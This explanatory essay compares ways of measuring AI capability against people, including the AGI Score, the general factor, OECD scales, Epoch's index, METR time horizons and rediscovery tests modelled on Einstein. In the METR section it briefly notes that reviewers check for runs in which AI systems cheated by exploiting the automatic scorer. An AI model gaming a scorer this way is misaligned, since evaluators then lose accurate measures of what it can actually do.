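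Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that a score of 100 percent stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not for the average adult or just anyone with a college degree. Their table of totals includes no people. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent and people averaged 88.9 percent on one spatial reasoning test that the Center for AI Safety used. If people fall short of full marks on other tasks too, GPT-5 was closer to a real educated adult than its score of 57 percent suggests.

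Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. Their own analysis suggests that some points are harder to earn than others, so the score probably doesn't show how much work remains. They expect ordinary engineering to deliver most of the missing points, but think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a public model will score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A straight line through the two existing scores reaches 95 percent in about September 2028, close to his first date. But a straight line fits any two scores, and this one assumes that the ten points for long-term memory storage will be as easy to earn as points for vocabulary.

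The scale can't extend to Einstein because it stops at 100 and was designed to cover abilities that well-educated people often have. The mathematics domain ends with calculus, and GPT-5 already has full marks in that domain, so a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points. Einstein would probably have scored about as well as many of his colleagues, or a little worse, since the sample questions are in English and the knowledge section covers American history and popular culture. In one of the few tasks that resemble a test of originality, the test-taker lists as many uses of a pencil as possible. Harder questions would raise the ceiling, but someone would then have to decide how many points to give general relativity relative to calculus, which is worth 2.

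### Criticisms of the AGI Score

Averaging lets a strength hide a failure, which is the main complaint of Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that a mind with no long-term memory can't be general, however high its average, because weak memory limits everything else it does. He replaces the average with a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. System A, with its 90 and 20, would get 55, 42 and 33. As p falls further, the result approaches the system's weakest score.

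Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 percent to 24 percent. GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4, but it is no longer above 50 percent. The 58 percent figure is one point higher than GPT-5's total in the current version of the definition.

His figures also depend on how he handles zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because it scored zero for memory storage, but Fourati reports 16 percent because he replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used 1 percent instead, the result would have been about 39 percent. In a simulation, he raises only GPT-5's memory storage score, from 0 to 30 percent. The ordinary average rises by just 3 points, but the geometric mean rises to about 54 percent. He supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score on it, 24 percent, is close to its results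 on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, because a score on that test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their total score "could be misleading", give the example of a system that scores 90 percent but has a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the ten domain scores as well. They also say that equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices. But they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which fits a geometric mean better than the sum they chose.

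A second objection concerns what to measure. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) argues that AGI is usually defined by results and that models of human cognition are not enough. Its rival index takes a weighted geometric mean of ten properties, including autonomy, planning, tool use and economic output. Hendrycks et al. deliberately exclude economic value, pointing out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. Both positions are coherent, but the indexes measure different things, so a system could score well on one and badly on the other without either index being wrong.

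*A bad definition of AGI*, a forum post, makes a less precise complaint. Its author had a language model make a change, asked whether the change was a good idea, and was told that it was not. A hairdresser who gave a customer exactly the requested haircut and then said it looked awful would not seem very intelligent, and the author thinks such behavior shows that the model lacks something most people have. One anecdote can't establish that, but the worry that the ten domains leave something out is fair. None of them is devoted to monitoring one's own thinking, which DeepMind's cognitive framework treats as a separate faculty. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive.

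### The general factor in people

One number works tolerably for people because their scores on different tests correlate. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, lay behind it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes later findings. In a typical set of mental tests, one general factor accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Researchers calculate this factor by finding the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variation between people across all the tests. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and they predict education, job performance and health.

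The choice of weights matters less when the abilities being combined are strongly correlated. Suppose one tester weights mathematics at 90 percent and memory at 10 percent, another does the reverse, and scores vary equally on both tests. If the two abilities are unrelated, the testers' totals have a correlation of only 0.22, so they will often disagree about who is more able. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.65, and at 0.9, the totals correlate at 0.93.

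Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small processes, and that scores would correlate because tests share some of them. Others think that abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history. Under any of these accounts, the general factor is a useful summary of people's scores, although it leaves out roughly half of the variation.

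### Whether AI models have a general factor

Recent studies treat AI models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models, and Krakauer's study includes 19 models with complete data.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
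|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, typical range | | | 40–60% |

The scores of AI models therefore correlate at least as strongly as people's do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation between pairs of benchmarks of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data and 0.56 in an earlier study. Using few tests inflates the share of variance that one factor explains, but not enough to account for Krakauer's result. If five tests all correlated with each other at 0.5, one factor would explain 60 percent of the variance.

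AI models' scores on different tests may be correlated for different reasons than people's are. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Similarly, newer AI models tend to beat older ones at everything, and Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations. AI companies also train their models on much of the same text and work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor they found was better described as achievement than as intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

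*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the factor in language models has nothing in common with human g. It attributes the factor to training data, model design, prompt wording and the way models break text into pieces. These are plausible influences, but the paper presents its claim as a theorem, and listing possible causes doesn't prove that there are no others. It also calculates a chance of about 1 in 10¹²⁰ that eight models would all get perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test by luck. This assumes that they all guess at random between two answers. A more likely explanation for the scores is that the test was too easy.

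The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. One factor explained 92 percent of the variation among the eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among the four released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to sell models specialized in step-by-step reasoning. This would make sense if such training improves mathematics far more than general knowledge. But with only four models, the first factor would explain at least a third of the variation even in random scores, and usually much more, so the drop is only suggestive, as Krakauer himself says.

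A strong general factor can also exist when abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number can rank the models correctly, but each model scores 60 points lower in memory than in mathematics. If people score 60 in both, every model is better than people at mathematics and worse at memory, which no single number can show. An ability that all models lack doesn't contribute to the general factor, because a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

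Krakauer's own general score, for example, runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 scores 58 on this scale, compared with its AGI Score of 27. The 58 is GPT-4's position between those two models, so it would change if a model better than o1-preview joined the sample, even if GPT-4 stayed the same.

### The OECD's nine scales

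The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, reports a profile instead of a total. Its AI Capability Indicators, which it has published in a trial version, describe five levels in each of nine domains. Researchers in each field wrote the descriptions and used benchmarks, examples of existing systems and expert judgement to rate AI. Six of the scales show the kind of result this gives:

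| Domain | Best level reached | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Using all media, and learning continuously |
| Social interaction | 2 | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
| Creativity | 3 | Refining work to suit its context, about as well as most people |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Knowing how far to trust one's own judgement in unfamiliar fields |
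| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from the world and from others |
| Vision | 3 | Near-human results despite large changes in lighting and shape |

The other three are problem solving, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Even a single level for problem solving proved too simple. Language models can take in problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but the OECD places the kinds of problems they can solve reliably nearer to level 1.

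Readers can look up what a described level means. Level 2 in social interaction, for example, means that a system recognizes emotions from tone and context but struggles with groups. A score of 57 percent gives no such detail. However, the OECD's ratings rest partly on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they are out of date. Some of the descriptions are also debatable. The OECD places a personal and funny wedding speech at level 4 in creativity, above current systems, though many people have used chatbots to write one.

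The levels cannot be averaged, because they are ordinal and the top level means different things in different domains. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as people do, but in creativity it means matching world-class creators, for example by writing an acclaimed international bestseller. A system with ordinary human eyesight and creativity would therefore be at level 5 in vision and level 4 in creativity. The creativity scale is the only one of the six whose top level requires something like genius, and its examples come from fashion, publishing and technology rather than theoretical physics.

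### When to use a profile and when to use one figure

A profile is more useful than a single score when a task depends on particular abilities. A clinic that wants an assistant to follow patients for months needs to know whether the system can remember what they told it earlier, which a high average doesn't show. The clinic could avoid choosing weights by setting a minimum score for each ability it needs and rejecting any system that falls below one. Researchers also need the separate scores to decide what to work on. Khoja and Hiscott's most useful conclusion, that long-term memory is the hardest remaining problem, comes from the profile rather than the combined score of 57 percent.

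An AI's profile of abilities also matters for judging how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic virus could arrive before AGI does. Such a system might have a modest AGI Score because it is weak in unrelated abilities, such as recognizing rhythm, but those weaknesses would not make it any safer.

Some decisions require a single figure. A company that can buy only one system has to rank the candidates, a forecast needs a threshold that can be checked, and a contract that takes effect when AI reaches some level must define that level. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, but accountants could agree on whether the threshold had been met.

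The combined score is most useful when someone chooses its weights to suit the decision at hand, before seeing the results. If a buyer knows only that mathematics should count for 50 to 65 percent, the choice between systems A and B is still open, because they tie when it counts for 57 percent. If the range is 60 to 80 percent, A wins at every weight. The ranking also needs checking against the scores' margins of error. The research group Epoch AI publishes a range with each score on its index of AI capability.

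Changing the tests can move a combined score as much as changing the systems can. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. The Decoder reported that when the company replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50. GPT-5.2 led the new ranking with 50 points and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was third with 48, but running the tests cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2 and $988 for Gemini. A buyer who also cares about price would have to weight it too, which could easily reverse the order.

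## Scales built from task difficulty and working time

The same score means more on a hard test than on an easy one, which is why the top score on Artificial Analysis's index could fall from 73 to 50 without any model getting worse. Item response theory, a statistical method, corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the test takers together, from a record of who succeeded at which tasks. Psychologists developed it for exams, and AI researchers now use it to put very weak and very strong models on one scale. One such scale uses hours of human work as its unit, so a system's ability can be expressed as a percentage of the hours that general relativity took.

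### Item response theory

In a common form of the theory, the chance that a test taker succeeds at a task is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes as the gap between them grows. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. With a = 1, two systems with abilities of 1 and 3 would do as follows on three tasks:

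| Task difficulty | System with θ = 1 | System with θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% |

Researchers estimate both the abilities and the difficulties from the successes and failures, using a computer to search for the values that make those results most probable. The systems don't all have to attempt the same tasks. If one model took only an old test and another took only a new one, a third model that took both can link the two tests.

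The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so θ has no natural zero. Adding 10 to both abilities and all three difficulties changes none of the percentages in the table, but it raises the abilities from 1 and 3 to 11 and 13, so the weaker system's ability goes from 33 percent of the stronger one's to 85 percent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that analysts can also stretch the scale, so the size of the unit is a convention too.

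The difference between two scores doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is. In this example the two systems are 2 units apart, so the stronger system's odds of success are 7.4 times the weaker one's on every task. Chess ratings follow the same formula, with opponents in place of tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability. A model's ECI score is its ability. Epoch put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. The ratio of these scores doesn't measure relative ability, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4's score is 75 percent of Astra's, but it would be 39 percent if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, which would not change any prediction.

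The index does support comparisons between gains. GPT-5 scored 150, so OpenAI's models gained 24.2 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 17 from GPT-5 to Astra. The second gain is 70 percent of the first, and would be even if Epoch moved the zero or changed the unit. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, compared rates of gain on Anthropic's own version of the index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That ratio is also unaffected by the choice of zero or unit, but it depends on a point meaning the same at the top of the scale as lower down.

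Giving each model a single ability score is also a simplification. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 (one point below Epoch's other figure) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. The overall ranking is therefore the wrong one for someone choosing a programming assistant.

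An ECI score doesn't correspond to anything a person can do, which is a larger problem for anyone comparing AI with people. Epoch gave six models, including two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an Epoch employee. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off, since not tying the scale to an outside quantity lets Epoch combine many different benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

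### How METR measures a time horizon

METR bases its scale on working time. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a stated probability.

The measurement starts with the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. The shortest take a person a few seconds. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes one that takes programmers about eight hours, in which they speed up a tool for testing trades by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

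METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. Failed attempts don't count, so if three engineers each finish a task in an hour and a fourth never finishes, it is a one-hour task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead.

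Each AI system gets six runs at each task. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting the scorer. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each system. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent is the 50 percent time horizon, and the 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve.

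Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, including these three:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

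Opus 4.6's odds of success fall from 4-to-1 on 70-minute tasks to even on 12-hour tasks. Those lengths are about 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third.

Hours have a true zero and a unit, so one horizon can meaningfully be divided by another. Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon is 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5. But the ratio also depends on the chosen success rate. Opus 4.6's horizon is twice GPT-5.2's at 50 percent but only 6 percent longer at 80 percent. The ratio also compares task lengths. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, or 0.6 percent of Opus 4.6's, whereas the misguided division of ECI scores made GPT-4 look like three quarters of an even newer model.

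The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is how long the task takes people, though it is often misread as the time the model can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains this distinction and adds that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50 percent in a 50 percent horizon is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

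### The ceiling of the task suite

METR needs tasks that a system fails to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The data therefore only weakly limit how high its horizon could be, and the confidence interval extends to 60.6 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. In May 2026, METR added a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

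Changing the task suite also changes the estimated horizons of older models. METR (2026) reported that the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. Horizons also depend on test conditions. In *Think Fast*, a different suite, models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50 percent horizon on that suite at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A horizon in hours is therefore incomplete without a description of the tasks and conditions used to measure it.

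Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but people have to do them first. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), focuses on public models and the abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the previous one, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, the accuracy of those estimates now matters more.

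### Whether working time measures difficulty

How long people take on a task is a useful substitute for its difficulty only if AI systems fail more often on the longer tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into METR's problems but called the premise flawed. He found some of the steps strange, including rating each problem by how long an expert takes to solve it.

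Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, then compared those difficulties with the human times. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve, which allows for this flat stretch, outperformed METR's straight line at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it.

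This is good evidence that Marcus's objection is too sweeping for software tasks, but the evidence is weaker for other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that how long a task takes humans was only loosely related to AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by orders of magnitude.

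Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences, which includes automatic scoring, no need to deal with other people or AI agents, and few limits on resources. A time horizon measured on tidy tasks is therefore likely to overstate what a system can do with messy ones. Witkin goes further and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since software engineers are knowledge workers and some of their tasks come with clear instructions.

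*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures published by OpenAI on how its coding agents perform on internal research tasks. The agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 percent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. A curve like METR's fitted to these two figures reaches 50 percent at a little over two hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated months earlier for Opus 4.6. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap between benchmarks and company data to mechanical scoring, which favors well-defined tasks.

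The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give their agents, and the company warns that they may have chosen different kinds of tasks as the agents improved. The kind of work also matters at least as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring the training of models, but only 25 percent of jobs writing code to run and serve them.

### General relativity as a 16,000-hour task

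Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years, from 1907 to 1915, or 16,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. An AI system's horizon of 16 hours, the longest that the Time Horizon 1.1 suite can measure reliably, would be 0.1 percent of that time. Ten doublings would bring it to 16,384 hours, slightly more than Einstein's total.

This calculation is meaningful, unlike a percentage of an IQ or an ECI score, because both quantities are in hours and the answer would be the same in minutes. It also doesn't depend much on the exact number of hours. Einstein had a full-time job at the Swiss patent office until 1909, and he also taught and worked on quantum theory. If only half of the 16,000 hours went into his work on gravity, the system would be at 0.2 percent and nine doublings away.

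But completing a task that takes 0.1 percent of the working time doesn't mean completing 0.1 percent of the theory. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. By that rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a system that can do a thousand separate 16-hour jobs has not done a 16,000-hour one, and it may not have done any part of general relativity.

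Working time is also a poor guide to difficulty. A typist who manages 40 words a minute would need almost 17,000 hours to copy out an encyclopedia of 40 million words, slightly longer than Einstein spent on general relativity. METR's rule would exclude the copying because several typists could share it. But the remaining long tasks can still differ in difficulty, and Einstein's hours don't measure how difficult his was.

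The main omission from that record is everyone who would have failed. Suppose 1,000 physicists had started on gravity in 1907. If all of them had found the theory after eight years, general relativity would be a 16,000-hour task by METR's method. If one had found it after eight years and the others never had, the result would be the same, because the method averages only successful attempts. The second case is surely closer to the truth, since most physicists would not have found general relativity however long they worked. Leaving out failures probably matters less for routine programming, where competent people usually finish. METR can also ask an expert for an estimate when too few people succeed, but no expert knows how long a typical physicist would take to find general relativity, or whether one ever would.

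The same problem is more clear-cut for the Riemann hypothesis. In 167 years, no mathematician working without AI had proved it, so a scale based on how long people took to complete tasks cannot rate it, or any other problem that nobody has solved.

It is also unclear when to start timing Einstein. METR starts timing when an engineer has the instructions, but nobody gave Einstein a description of general relativity to derive. The choice of starting point greatly changes the estimate for special relativity. Einstein later said that he completed it within five weeks of a conversation with his friend Michele Besso that led him to the key idea. At 40 hours a week, that is 200 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would be 8 percent of the time needed and less than four doublings away. But he also traced the theory to a puzzle about light that occurred to him ten years earlier, when he was 16. Ten working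 years would be 20,000 hours, which would make special relativity a longer task than general relativity.

Specifying a problem can be most of the work. Hilbert reached his own version of the gravitational equations less than five months after Einstein's Göttingen lectures. That is about 800 working hours, one twentieth of Einstein's total. Like METR's engineers, he started with much of the problem already specified.

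METR's November update has some direct evidence on this point. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which involves deciding what is worth measuring, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a small sample of open-ended work, and neither task is physics, but both results suggest that a model can have a long horizon on well-specified tasks without having the judgment to choose a good problem.

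The extrapolation also spans a factor of more than 500, from the longest task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite to general relativity. Taken literally, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives it a 1.4 percent chance of completing a 16,000-hour task, or about 1 success in 70 attempts. Yet 70 runs of a model from February 2026 seem unlikely to produce general relativity from the physics of 1907. The formula gives a nonzero chance of success for a task of any length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why much longer tasks should follow the same line. Difficulty might rise steeply beyond 30 hours, or it might flatten out as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, in which case AI would cover the ten doublings sooner than the trend suggests.

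### Scales with no human on them

Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks using human reference points is a mistake. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that most tests check whether a system behaves like an intelligent person, and that behaving this way doesn't necessarily make it intelligent. In 2026, he and his colleagues published an alternative in *Nature Communications* based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

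A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses are different, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can print them. Finding a short program for some data means finding its pattern, and a system that has found the pattern can predict what comes next. Zenil thinks science has progressed in the same way. Astronomers, for example, collected long tables of planetary positions and then found a few laws that reproduced them.

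The researchers tested language models on abstraction, on predicting and generating short sequences, and on inverse problems, which require working out what produced a given result. For the first hundred powers of two, for example, a program that starts at 1 and keeps doubling is a better answer than one that lists all hundred numbers, because it also gives the next number. A perfect system would find every pattern and would not claim to predict the random parts. Zenil calls such a system superintelligent, and by his definition no human can be superintelligent.

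Newer versions of some language models scored lower on the test than their predecessors. Zenil takes this as a sign that companies are training models to do well on tests built around people, at the expense of deeper abilities. That could be right, but the test may instead measure something narrower than intelligence. Over the same period, AI systems got much better at mathematics and programming, which also involve finding and using patterns. Checking would require evidence from outside the test, such as whether models with higher scores are better at finding laws in real scientific data.

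Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that no program can find the shortest program for every possible piece of data, so testers have to rely on approximations. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. The choice of language makes little difference for long data, but for short sequences it can change which of two sequences counts as simpler.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a related scale, a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", a mathematically defined ideal that nobody can build. The team includes Legg and Hutter, whose 2007 formula was an earlier attempt at a single scale. Yet the paper still describes superintelligence by comparison with people, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Most readers need a human reference point to understand what the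 positions below the ideal mean.

Computing efficiency is a more practical measure, and it has no human reference point. Ord notes that some recent models of AI progress track how much computing power a system needs to do a fixed amount of work, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Efficiency has a true zero, so percentages are valid. A system that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much of the same work, but it may be no better at work it couldn't do before. Ord therefore calls the rapid growth in these models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

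Zenil's test could show that a system finds 40 percent of the patterns in a set of sequences. That percentage would be meaningful, but it would not show whether the system was at the level of a student or of Einstein. Researchers could give students the same sequences for comparison, but they would again face the problems of choosing and testing a human baseline. The test would also measure a skill that had little to do with Einstein's reputation. He used a few principles and some help with the geometry to work out what physics should explain, and he might well have done badly at guessing which program had produced a string of digits.

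## Testing whether a system can repeat a past discovery

Another way to compare AI with Einstein is to test whether a system can repeat one of his discoveries. In a rediscovery test, a system gets the knowledge scientists had before a breakthrough and has to reach the breakthrough itself. Judges can compare the system's answer with the correct one, which they know people were able to find. But the training data of almost every capable AI system also includes the answer, and most of the work in designing a rediscovery test goes into dealing with this problem.

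### The Einstein test as a procedure

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing AI on "creative and disruptive insights", by which they mean ideas that were absent from human knowledge before a certain date and changed human affairs after it. They include special relativity and quantum mechanics, although many people developed the latter over many years. They exclude penicillin because its discovery depended on chance, and the periodic table because they regard it as the product of an exhaustive search. They prefer discoveries in physics and mathematics, where judges can check whether a theory in unfamiliar notation is formally equivalent to the original.

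A committee of AI experts, historians of science and specialists in the field would run the test. For special relativity, it would go like this:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it. The committee checks the plan for anything that would steer the system towards an answer.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen. The developers may not tune the system for it.
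3. The committee supplies a dataset of everything people knew before Einstein's 1905 paper, and nothing later.
4. The developers train the system on this data, which it can consult again during the test.
5. The committee gives the system the questions that occupied physicists at the time, worded so that they contain no hint of the solution.
6. A separate team answers requests for experimental results, as long as people could have done the experiment at the time.

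The test ends when the system presents a theory or gives up. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the original or more general, and fails if the theory is incomplete or incorrect. The committee also limits time and computing power, and it can refuse an experiment far more expensive than any the original discoverers needed.

Benrimoh and his co-authors don't want the test to reveal to the system that an answer exists. This is sensible because a physicist in 1904, unlike a student taking an exam, could not be sure that the puzzles about light had a solution.

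An earlier proposal, *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024), would not let the system train on human knowledge. The system would get mathematical software and either a large amount of data or an environment to experiment in. Its first task would be to work out from observations of the night sky that the planets orbit the sun. Excluding human knowledge prevents most leakage, meaning information about the answer that reaches the system through its training data, prompt or grader. However, it also rules out language models, and it requires the system to do more than Copernicus did, since he had studied Ptolemy's astronomy.

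In the best-known version, proposed by Demis Hassabis in February 2026, a system whose training data stops in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. The 1911 cutoff makes this easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and Hermann Minkowski had recast special relativity as the geometry of four-dimensional spacetime in 1908. If the cutoff falls late enough in 1911, the training data would also include Einstein's paper predicting that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. The system would therefore start halfway through Einstein's eight years of work on the theory. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would exclude all these results and make the test much harder.

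Elon Musk reportedly objected that passing the test would show more than human-level ability. The objection is reasonable if "human-level" means what most people can do, since very few physicists in 1911 could have passed. But if the term covers anything a person has ever done, Einstein's success puts the test within the human range. Either way, the test is a very strict minimum for AGI, because a system could fail it and still do most people's jobs.

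### Models that have only read old books

Michael Hla attempted a test of this kind in April 2026 with a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a language model on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. The model had 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He then gave it four problems from the physics that led to quantum theory and relativity, and a modern AI model graded its answers.

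The model got a few answers partly right. It wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla himself doubted that the model was doing much reasoning and thought it was too small for that.

His doubts seem justified. A model could get something close to the first answer from Newton, who thought that light was a stream of particles. Einstein went further in 1905 by proposing that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency, so when light knocks electrons out of a metal, their maximum energy should rise in a straight line with the frequency. A model that derived this relationship would be much more impressive. The second answer resembles Einstein's idea of 1907, which was only the start of his work on general relativity.

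The shortage of old text is a serious limitation. A common rule of thumb, from 2022 DeepMind research, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hla had fewer than 7, so by that rule he had only enough text for a model a third as large. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla had.

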